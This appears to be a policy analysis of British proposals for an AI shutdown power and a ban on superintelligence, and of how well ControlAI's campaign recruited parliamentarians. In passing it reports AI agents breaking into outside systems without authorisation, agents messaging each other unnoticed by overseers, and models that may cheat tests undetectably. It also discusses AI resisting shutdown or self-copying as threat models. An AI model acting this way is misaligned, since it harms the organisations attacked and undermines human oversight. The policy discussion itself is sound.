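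| A register of states that threaten British cyber-security | 151 | 258 |
| A bar on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

MPs did not vote on NC12, and the bill left the Commons without the shutdown power. Even the most popular of the three defeated proposals lost by 84 votes, so Sobel's twelve sponsors would have needed the support of many more MPs to win.

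### The Lords version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed ControlAI's statement, revived the idea with Baroness Kidron. Their clause appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to 21 August. The clause keeps most of Sobel's wording, with some important changes.

| | NC12 | Lords clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that ministers could shut down | Those that a data centre "used or deployed" | Any deployed on a substantial scale in Britain |
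| An unreleased model causes the harm | Probably not an emergency | An emergency if the model runs in a data centre |
| Who must prepare for an order | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty for failing to prepare | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Including AI providers was the biggest improvement, because the company that runs a model can usually switch it off more precisely than the data centre's owner can.

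Kidron also proposed "red lines". Before offering certain AI services in Britain, a company would have had to satisfy AISI that the services could not, among other things, resist shutdown, dangerously copy themselves or carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. This would have been a much heavier burden than an emergency power, because it is far harder to prove that a model cannot do something than to show that it has not done it so far. The clause applied only to AI that was a "relevant digital service" under the bill, and Kidron tabled another amendment to find out whether chatbots counted.

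Peers tabled the shutdown clause for Grand Committee, where the Lords does not hold votes and a single objection can stop an amendment. The clause therefore could not pass there without the government's agreement. In November, TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* described the proposal as "gone".

### Can Britain "simply turn AI off"?

The Cabinet Office told BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). Clement-Jones countered, also to the BBC, that a power to shut systems down would be a "vital safety net" against a "runaway system", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

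The Cabinet Office was right about the limits of a British order. Those limits are a reason not to rely on a kill switch, but they are no argument against having one. Britain can close its airspace even though aircraft keep flying elsewhere. Ministers would not need a treaty to turn off computers in Britain, so Mondaq's other commentary goes too far in arguing that a kill switch can be effective only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

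The practical objections are stronger. TechRadar's contributor, an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the incident itself. He would rather companies knew which passwords and networks each agent could reach, so they could cut off only the one causing the problem.

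He adds that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is true, but the power was meant to end an incident that had already started, and it can only be used once somebody notices the incident. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A minister would have had no reason to use a shutdown power during those days, which is why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience pairs emergency powers with a duty to report incidents.

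A shutdown system could also become a target for hackers. In the June debate, MPs worried about foreign kill switches in imported equipment, including hundreds of Chinese buses in Norway and Denmark. A hostile state that took over the British government's channel for shutdown orders could shut down data centres by sending orders that appeared to come from a minister. The risk would be smaller if the channel carried only messages and trained staff at the data centre checked each order before acting on it. NC12 would have allowed this arrangement but not required it.

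### An attack from three countries

Suppose an American company runs a popular model in data centres near London, in Ireland and in Virginia. Agents using the model start breaking into hospital networks and the systems that control the electricity supply. All of NC12's conditions are met, and the minister orders the model shut down in Britain.

If the London operators can identify the computers running the model, they turn them off, and the attack loses some of its capacity. Otherwise, the minister may have to close whole buildings. That would also shut down other customers' systems, possibly including hospital records, until the operator completed the compulsory review.

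The copies in Ireland and Virginia would keep running. The company's software might send British users' requests there automatically, as it would during a power cut in London. The agents could continue to attack British hospitals over the internet, and NC12 gave ministers no clear power to block that traffic. The order would work much better if the attack depended on the computers in London, for example because an AI had taken over a British data centre, one of the dangers Sobel described to the Commons.

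Under the Lords clause, the minister could have applied the order to the whole AI system, not just its British copies. Only the company could easily withdraw the model in all three countries. It would probably do so after a phone call, since few businesses want to be responsible for attacks on hospitals. The legal power would matter if the company denied that its model was to blame or thought a shutdown would cost too much. A British court could punish the company's staff and operations in Britain, but it would struggle to enforce an order in Virginia.

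Neither version would do much against an open-weight model running on the attackers' own computers abroad. Hospitals and electricity companies would have to protect themselves by disconnecting the affected systems and cancelling stolen passwords.

### What ministers can already order

Britain has somewhat more power to act than Sobel suggested. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting health services or energy supplies. These regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed, so they could probably require a British data centre to switch off. They must be necessary and urgent, they need Parliament's approval within seven days of ministers presenting them, and they last at most 30 days.

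But officials would have to draft these regulations during the attack, and the data centre's staff would never have practised carrying them out. The best argument for NC12 is therefore its preparations. A minister who can lawfully close a data centre still needs to know who to call, and the person who answers needs to know which machines to turn off and what else will fail when they do.

The bill's own national security orders may also help once in force, since ministers will be able to give them to data centre operators. In August, the government proposed further powers to make essential services stop using technology from companies it considers a security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). In the imagined attack, such an order would protect a hospital that used the dangerous model itself, wherever the model ran, but not one that the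 agents were attacking from outside.

### A power to investigate instead

The government was less opposed to intervention than its reply to the BBC suggested. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The objection that blocking access is pointless because people can misuse AI elsewhere would apply to these powers too.

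On 19 October, the government tabled its own AI amendment to the bill. It wanted to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and it planned to follow the amendment with regulations and a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagreed about how far the clause went. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an UnHerd opinion article, wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A foreign developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if, say, a British energy company used its model. Smith complained that the clause had arrived so late that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it. She also feared that more regulation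 would slow Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US.

In *Cyber security*, an article for LBC, Miller wrote that the clause did too little. It would let the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, he wrote, but would leave companies to decide whether to report near misses. In a Commons debate on the bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name an incident the clause would cover, and he said he might need to answer by letter.

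The regulations will determine which of them is more accurate. Neither describes a shutdown power. But if Smith is right about the clause's reach, the government accepts that British law can place duties on foreign developers, which weakens its argument that national action is futile.

That November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than NC12 by calling for a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could act before a disaster, and on models the public had never used. It would also have to judge which training runs were dangerous, which is harder than judging whether hospitals are under attack. The committee's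 plan needs an AI bill, which Burnham has not promised, whereas a shutdown power could have gone into the cyber bill.

Burnham endorses part of the idea behind NC12 in his first guardrail, that people can step in when an AI system goes wrong. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Lake welcomed his plan for a G20 agreement because AI systems "do not respect national borders". An agreement could help with the computers in Ireland and Virginia. Burnham could act without asking any other government on the ones near London, by requiring their operators to prepare for a shutdown.

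## Whether a British law could ban superintelligence

Ministers would use a shutdown power against an AI system that already exists. Alex Sobel also wants to stop anyone from building the most dangerous kind, and on 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Parliament could pass such a law, and a court could apply it easily in a few cases. Deciding which of today's AI projects it made illegal would be much harder, and companies could avoid it by moving the work to another country.

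### From Downing Street to the Commons

On its campaign page, ControlAI says that it presented a full draft bill to No. 10, and invites MPs and peers to champion a "surgical bill" on frontier AI. The government did not adopt the draft, so ControlAI needed a backbencher to take it up. The page does not say when the draft was presented, and the text may have changed before Sobel took it up. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write the later draft.

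ControlAI had published the bill by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told MPs nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control and that, if built in Britain, it would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

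The details below come from ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, not a text printed by Parliament. The definition of superintelligence that lawyers quoted after Sobel's speech matches the draft almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed.

### What the draft would make a crime

ControlAI defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Most other definitions of superintelligence compare AI with human intelligence.

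Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Under the British wording, courts would have to decide whether an AI could overpower the police, rather than measure its intelligence. But that depends on the police's defences as well as on the AI. If the government neglected its computer security, a fairly ordinary hacking system could come to meet the legal definition of superintelligence without any change to the system.

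The definition also does not require a system to act autonomously. Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be an entity in its own right, not a tool, but the wording could cover a cyber-weapon that people control throughout. ControlAI pointed out at the time that his shutdown amendment, NC12, referred to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security". Adding "autonomously" to the bill would be an easy improvement.

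The draft would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, to help someone else develop it, or to run it. Covering recklessness matters because few companies would admit that they meant to build something that could defeat the army.

The draft also covers what it calls precursors, meaning the things a developer would need on the way to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What it includes | What the draft would do |
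|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Make major suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and report suspected crimes |
| Skills | An AI's ability to hack, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it |

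The Home Secretary would set the precautions in regulations. The precautions would have to include filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the dangerous skills. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduced a specific risk before making the regulations, and review that explanation at least every six months afterwards.

The list of skills also widens the main ban. Work "designed to produce a material improvement" in any of them counts as helping to develop superintelligence. An engineer who deliberately made an AI much better at hacking could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill, even if the AI was far from superintelligent. Good intentions or compliance with an industry code would not be a defence.

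An individual could be imprisoned for life for developing superintelligence or automating AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. The draft makes no exception for computers that belong to an innocent cloud company.

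The Home Secretary would enforce the law but could delegate this to another public body. AISI would be the obvious choice because it already tests frontier models, though the draft does not name it. Inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system there. They could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass next time. The Home Secretary could issue a notice suspending a company's work if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law and that the work could contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no time limit on these notices and provides no appeal against them.

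Finally, the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The draft requires at least one ministerial meeting with other countries every six months and an annual report to Parliament. Ministers would have to involve the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary would decide whether to involve China.

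### A protein model, a hacking agent and a machine that improves itself

A model that predicts the shapes of proteins would be legal under the draft. It counts as an AI system, but it cannot overpower the police, and scientists decide what to do with its predictions. But a narrow model that only designed chips for AI could be banned if it chose its own methods without a person approving them, because automated AI research includes chip design.

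Today's frontier agents are harder to classify. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had one of the precursor skills, since they gained unauthorised access without a person directing each step. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of three organisations, after a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left the models connected to the internet.

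Breaking into a company falls far short of disabling the police, but the definition also counts the government as an authority. In November, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions led officials to take some services offline, the Associated Press reported. If an agent could do this to several departments at once, a prosecutor could argue that it was legally superintelligent, though few AI researchers would call it that. A court would have to predict what the agent could do to departments it had never attacked and decide whether the damage would be "serious".

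The precursor rules would affect the developer sooner. Suppose a British company trains the agent's successor to write better software, and the successor also becomes much better at hacking. The company can say it did not design the training for that purpose, but the draft presumes that work connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would then need to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

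The company might not know until after training whether the improvement was "material". For the precautions, the draft uses the test of whether an expert would see a meaningful increase in the skill, but it does not apply this test to the main offence. Since new frontier models have kept getting better at hacking, almost any attempt to train one in Britain would carry some legal risk. This could restrict British AI companies much more than the ban on superintelligence.

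The money-making skill has an even lower threshold. An agent meets it if it can independently obtain enough money to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". An agent that runs a small online shop could probably earn enough to rent a server. Improving that agent might then count as a step towards superintelligence, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

The draft works best on a system that improves itself, because nobody has to predict how powerful later versions might become. If a company in Cambridge let an AI design, train and test its own successors without anyone approving the AI's plans, the company would break the ban on automated AI research from the start, even if the early versions were harmless.

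The same project could be legal if a person approved the AI's goals and methods before each important stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when judging an AI's skills, but it does not repeat this rule for automated research. An engineer who approved hundreds of plans without reading them might therefore keep the project legal. A better clause would require the person to understand each plan and be able to reject it.

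Even after testing, inspectors could not be sure whether the Cambridge system had become superintelligent. According to Mondaq, AISI's research suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so a reassuring result would not be proof. Inspectors also could not safely test the system by letting it try to defeat the army. The drafters' solution is to act earlier, on observable skills and methods, but this also covers much of the work that AI companies do now.

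### The September letter and the government's answer

In a letter on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also included Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former first minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. They asked for a ban, which is not in ControlAI's campaign statement.

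The signers also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". A G20 agreement would need the consent of both the United States and China. A coalition would be easier to form because it could go ahead without either, but it might leave out the countries where companies are most likely to build superintelligence.

The government had already declined to support the bill. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. After the letter, Stan reported that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. None of the guardrails that Burnham later proposed for the G20 would ban superintelligence.

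The bill was due for its second reading, when MPs could have debated its general principles, on 13 November, but it is unclear whether they reached it. Mondaq expected the bill to make little progress without government backing. Burnham's answers to the Liaison Committee on 30 November gave no sign that his government had changed its position.

### Could the Home Office catch anyone?

A large training run is hard to hide from the company that owns the computers. Under the draft, data centre operators would know which customers were using unusual amounts of computing power, and inspectors could visit them. This should work fairly well against a big developer, but much less well against a small group improving the hacking skills of a model they had downloaded, because they might need only a few machines.

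The draft therefore also relies on people inside AI companies to report what they see. Some are willing to speak out. According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But employees who worked on an illegal project could be guilty themselves, so they would need protection before coming forward.

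The draft bill would protect people who report crimes under it and create a scheme for companies that report their own accidents. The Home Secretary would have six months after the bill became law to set up both, but the offences would take effect after three months. For up to three months, an engineer could face prosecution without a protected way to report the crime.

The bill also has simpler drafting faults. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions mistakenly cites a subsection that only requires the Home Secretary to review them. Parliament could easily correct this if it had time to examine the bill. Defining "material improvement" precisely would take far longer, because evaluators would have to agree on how to measure each skill and keep the measurements current.

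### When the work moves abroad

The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work happens in Britain. It could cover engineers in London who train a model on American computers, but the company could avoid the law by moving them to California. It could then sell the finished model to British customers, because the draft does not make access to the British market depend on how a company trained its models. The Home Secretary could, however, restrict a dangerous model in an emergency.

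Most frontier developers are American, so a British ban on developing superintelligence would do little by itself to prevent it. Google DeepMind's London staff are the main exception, but the company already has offices in California.

Critics made a similar objection before there was a bill. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records Lord Hunt asking the government to propose an international moratorium and thanking ControlAI for its help. Lord Patel replied that moratoriums would not work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). He wanted Britain to cooperate with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia, and to set limits that still allowed innovation.

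Hunt argues that governments have reached agreements on contentious subjects before, even if times are difficult now. He thinks the great powers have a selfish reason to agree, because a country racing to build superintelligence could lose control of its own military systems. This argument is persuasive if leaders believe they would lose control. A government that expects its AI to stay obedient will see a military advantage instead, and Mondaq's view is that fear of giving rivals that advantage makes agreement unlikely.

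Miotti accepts that a national ban is not enough. He says any American ban must come with a policy, shared with allies, to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere. Deterrence would mean threatening countries that refused to join, and Britain alone could not credibly threaten the United States or China. Sobel made a smaller claim on PoliticsHome, that his proposal would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

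In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a former defence secretary argues that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on prohibiting superintelligence. He had long considered nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity. But if superintelligence would be as dangerous as he and Sobel believe, a system in the United States would threaten British sovereignty almost as much as one in Britain.

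The American bill would deal with this problem far better because it would apply where most of the developers are. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as Senator Bernie Sanders' office calls it in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. But the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reports.

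### What Britain would give up

Lord Patel also warned against losing AI's benefits, such as protein research. In a December 2025 interview carried by California Insider, Miotti argued that Britain could ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors while leaving "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched. He is right about most protein models, but the precursor skills are improving in general-purpose models.

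Cyber-defence is the most awkward case. A security firm might train an AI to break into its clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. The clients have given permission, but an AI that can do this can usually break into other networks too. The firm would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and its good motive would not be a legal defence. The main prohibition also binds the Crown, so it could restrict similar work by the intelligence services while their foreign rivals continued.

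The draft requires the precautions to be proportionate to the risk and to go no further than needed to address the threat, but these limits do not apply to the main offence, which carries the life sentence. Parliament could exempt authorised security testing, as long as the testers kept their models secure. It could also drop the rule that treats any deliberate improvement in a precursor skill as a step towards superintelligence, and regulate those skills only through the precautions. These changes would make the law less strict than ControlAI wants, but they would make it much clearer to British developers what was illegal.

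Parliament could also delay the main ban until the United States adopted a similar one. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. A conditional law would test that offer. ControlAI would probably object that the condition might never be met. But the inspections and the rule on automated AI research could start at once, letting British officials examine unreleased models without a company's permission.

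## What a parliamentarian's signature is worth

More than 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter in support of Alex Sobel's bill, and within days the government said it would not back the bill. A signature does not oblige the politician who gave it, or anyone else, to do anything. Ministers have most reason to care about signatories who might vote against them, and MPs have yet to vote on any of ControlAI's proposals. But many signatories have made speeches, asked questions and proposed amendments.

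### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

In their May 2026 assessment, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. They chose the eight to vary in method, scale, political context and the commitment sought, and described all eight as well known and relatively successful. For each campaign they estimated how many people signed, how long that took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with "fewer resources and fewer advantages than any comparable campaign".

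Both have declared ties to ControlAI through the Torchbearer Community. ControlAI also supplied some of the data, and the assessment recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. But the two published enough figures for readers to test their conclusions.

Seven of the nine campaigns recruited parliamentarians. The yearly rates below come from dividing lgonza's totals by the length of each campaign.

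| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Period | Per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 | The Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | A referendum on the EU |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | An early day motion on climate change |
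| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | 17 | Open letters against net-zero policies |
| Results UK | More than 375 | 40 years | 9 | Membership of all-party parliamentary groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Broad environmental principles |

Of the other two campaigns, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign got pledges from 1,152 local councillors in about two months, and Greenpeace got them from 223,737 voters.

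### How fast was ControlAI?

ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's consists of 192 MPs and 54 peers. ControlAI signed up 93 people at Westminster, or about 70 a year, and roughly half of them were MPs. Its rate of about 35 MPs a year matches that of Zero Hour, which signed up its 192 MPs in five and a half years. ControlAI's faster overall rate therefore comes entirely from peers and devolved members. The People's Pledge signed up MPs about two and a half times as fast as ControlAI. If ControlAI's campaign began in September 2024, when it was already asking for signatures, all of its rates fall by a fifth.

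Average signing rates also make long campaigns look slow because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first. A fairer test would compare each campaign's first sixteen months. ControlAI's recruitment had already slowed by May 2026. If nobody else signed until the campaign was as old as Zero Hour's, its average would drop to 23 signatures a year.

The claim about resources does not match lgonza's own figures. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, Zero Hour had one or two, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a faction of Conservative MPs, had no staff. ControlAI gained about 31 names a year for each person working on Parliament, and Zero Hour gained 22 to 45. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to pressure MPs, while ControlAI had no such supporters at the start.

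The claim that the People's Pledge had advantages ControlAI lacked is stronger. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch, and a YouGov poll had already found 61% support for a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. According to lgonza, the US congressman Ted Lieu was then the only serving legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Getting 93 members of the British Parliament to sign one is impressive even if other campaigns grew as quickly.

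lgonza also calculates that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine pledge. The 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians. That is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, since the Commons has 650 members and the Lords between 750 and 850, depending on who counts. But the 32 devolved signatories sit in neither House. Without them, the share at Westminster is between 6% and 7%. Including them means adding the 279 seats that the devolved legislatures had at the time, which gives about 7%. The two campaigns therefore reached similar shares of the people they approached. The Palestine campaign did it with an online form, during a war that had brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets.

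### How much did each signer commit to?

lgonza rates the commitment that ControlAI asks for as "high". On that scale, signing an early day motion is a low commitment, and publicly backing specific legislation, which could damage a politician's career, is a high one. Zero Hour's supporters meet the higher standard because they endorsed a particular bill. ControlAI's do not, because the campaign statement names no bill. It asks the government to keep a promise from the manifesto on which every Labour MP had just stood for election.

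A Labour MP risks little by making that request, even in a statement that mentions extinction. The Conservatives in the Net Zero Scrutiny Group publicly opposed their own government's climate policy, which was probably riskier, yet lgonza rates their commitment as only "medium". "Medium" would suit ControlAI's statement too. The September letter deserves "high", because its signers backed a specific bill that went much further than Labour's manifesto.

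lgonza also describes ControlAI's request as a first. Linking it to extinction was new for a British parliamentary campaign, but Lord Holmes had introduced an AI bill in 2023 and Labour had promised its own before ControlAI sent its first email.

### Signatures and laws

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to win a law on cutting emissions. The campaign persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, brought more than 100 organisations into a coalition, and got 412 MPs to sign an early day motion. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate bill in the Queen's Speech. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, when no other country had a binding national climate law.

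The number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. Parliament has not passed Zero Hour's bill, although the campaign has the second-longest list of names behind a specific demand. The People's Pledge had the support of only 87 MPs, and the referendum it wanted took place in 2016.

How MPs might vote is probably a better guide to what their signatures are worth. The Big Ask's signers made up 64% of the Commons, so ministers knew that a climate bill would pass and that opposing one could end in defeat. The People's Pledge had signatures from far fewer than half of MPs, but in October 2011, seven months after its launch, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for an EU referendum. Both governments also had other reasons to act, such as widespread Conservative hostility to the EU in the case of the referendum.

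ControlAI is far from either position. If all the opposition parties voted together, more than 80 Labour MPs would have to join them to defeat the government, but 25 had signed by mid-May 2026. The opposition parties might not vote together, since only three Conservative MPs and one Liberal Democrat had signed.

Supporters can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from more parties, so a bad election for one party would remove a smaller share of them.

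lgonza's comparison cannot show how often a campaign with a hundred signatures fails, because it includes only campaigns that did fairly well. The authors concede that ControlAI's support may not turn into policy. Their conclusion that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction needs much more evidence than a recruitment rate.

### Two debates in the Lords

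The signatories were most active in January 2026. On the 8th, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron led a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, and on the 29th Lord Hunt led one on an international moratorium. Each was a "question for short debate", in which peers make brief speeches, a minister replies and nobody votes.

Comparing the speakers with the names on ControlAI's list from May 2026 gives the following count.

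| Debate | Speakers, excluding ministers | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 29 January | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones spoke both times, so eleven different signatories took part, a quarter of the 44 peers on the list. The list gives no dates, so some of the eleven may have signed after they spoke.

ControlAI helped prepare at least some of the speeches. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, records that Fairfax thanked it for its support and that Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Peers repeated one another so much that Baroness Cass dropped some of her quotations because peers had already heard them. On 29 January, Foster warned of systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". Seven weeks later,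 almost the same phrase appeared in the shutdown amendment, NC12, on which ControlAI had advised.

The nine signatories who spoke on 8 January did not all want the same thing. Fairfax asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, and Cass agreed with nearly everything Fairfax had said. Lord Goldsmith wanted a prohibition until people knew how to control it. Baroness Kidron spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Viscount Camrose asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better international coordination. All nine had signed the same three paragraphs, which are compatible with all of these positions.

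On 29 January, a peer's signature was a better guide to what they would say. The four signatories who spoke all favoured some kind of international moratorium or prohibition. Of the six other speakers, only Lord Strasburger did; he called it "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress it.

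Tarassenko also asked ministers to consult on forcing companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament transcript). That is close to the law Labour promised, and closer to the campaign statement than Kidron's speech or Camrose's was. The list therefore leaves out some people whose votes the campaign could probably win. Lord Holmes, who has twice introduced his own AI bill, is not on it either. On 4 June he led another Lords debate, on the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026).

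One of the most popular ideas in the two debates came from Baroness Harding, who had not signed. She reminded peers that in the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. She wanted a similar inquiry to decide what AI should be allowed to do before companies could do it. Hunt praised the idea when he opened his own debate, and Tarassenko supported it as an alternative to a moratorium.

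### Questions, amendments and a debate in the Commons

Signatories also raised the subject at question time. Hunt did so on 26 January (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and Baroness Berger asked on 3 February when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. A minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). By then the Lords had discussed superintelligence four times in less than four weeks. The government had to send a minister to answer each time, but none of them promised a bill.

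In the Commons, at least five of the twelve MPs who sponsored NC12 were on ControlAI's list: Sobel, Dawn Butler, John McDonnell, Ben Lake and Sir Desmond Swayne. At least two sponsors, George Freeman and Iqbal Mohamed, were not. Clement-Jones and Kidron, who revived the shutdown power in the Lords, are both signatories. An amendment takes more work than a speech, and a minister who rejects it has to respond to a specific proposal, so signatories who have sponsored one are more useful to the campaign than those who have only signed.

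Lake secured a debate on the risks of advanced AI for 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake would call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

The headline's "first" applies only to the main Commons chamber. MPs had debated AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, and NC12 had come up in the chamber in June as part of the cyber-security bill. Still, MPs must persuade a committee of backbenchers to grant a debate like Lake's, usually by showing that colleagues want to speak, which is much easier with a list of known supporters.

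### The same people on several lists

Campaigners can make their support look larger by citing several lists, because the lists share many names. The 14 MPs who signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind include all four Green MPs, all four Plaid Cymru MPs and Swayne, and all nine are also on ControlAI's list. Lord Browne, Kidron and the Bishop of Oxford also signed both.

The September letter matters more because its signers were ready to ask for a ban. Five of the best-known were McDonnell, Goldsmith, Foster, Lord Butler of Brockwell and Baroness Benjamin. All except Benjamin were on ControlAI's list in May. These five are not a representative sample of the more than 70 signers Stan reported, but the overlap between the letter and the list is probably large because ControlAI drafted the bill the signers were supporting.

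At least roughly 20 of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories did not sign the letter. Some may have been away or missed the request, and others presumably wanted regulation but not a ban. But if nearly everyone who signed the letter was also among the 93, most of the politicians who signed a mild statement went on to support a radical bill. That would be the best evidence so far that ControlAI was right to begin with the milder request.

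Supporters of a ban blurred this distinction before the letter existed. In the debate on 8 January, Goldsmith referred to numerous parliamentarians, "including many in this Room today", who had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. He may have had another letter in mind, because the statement that most of the speakers signed does not mention a prohibition. The LabourList contributor who proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal then cited the 100 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's statement. A minister who checked the wording could fairly reply that the 100 had not asked for a ban.

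### Backbenchers and ministers' diaries

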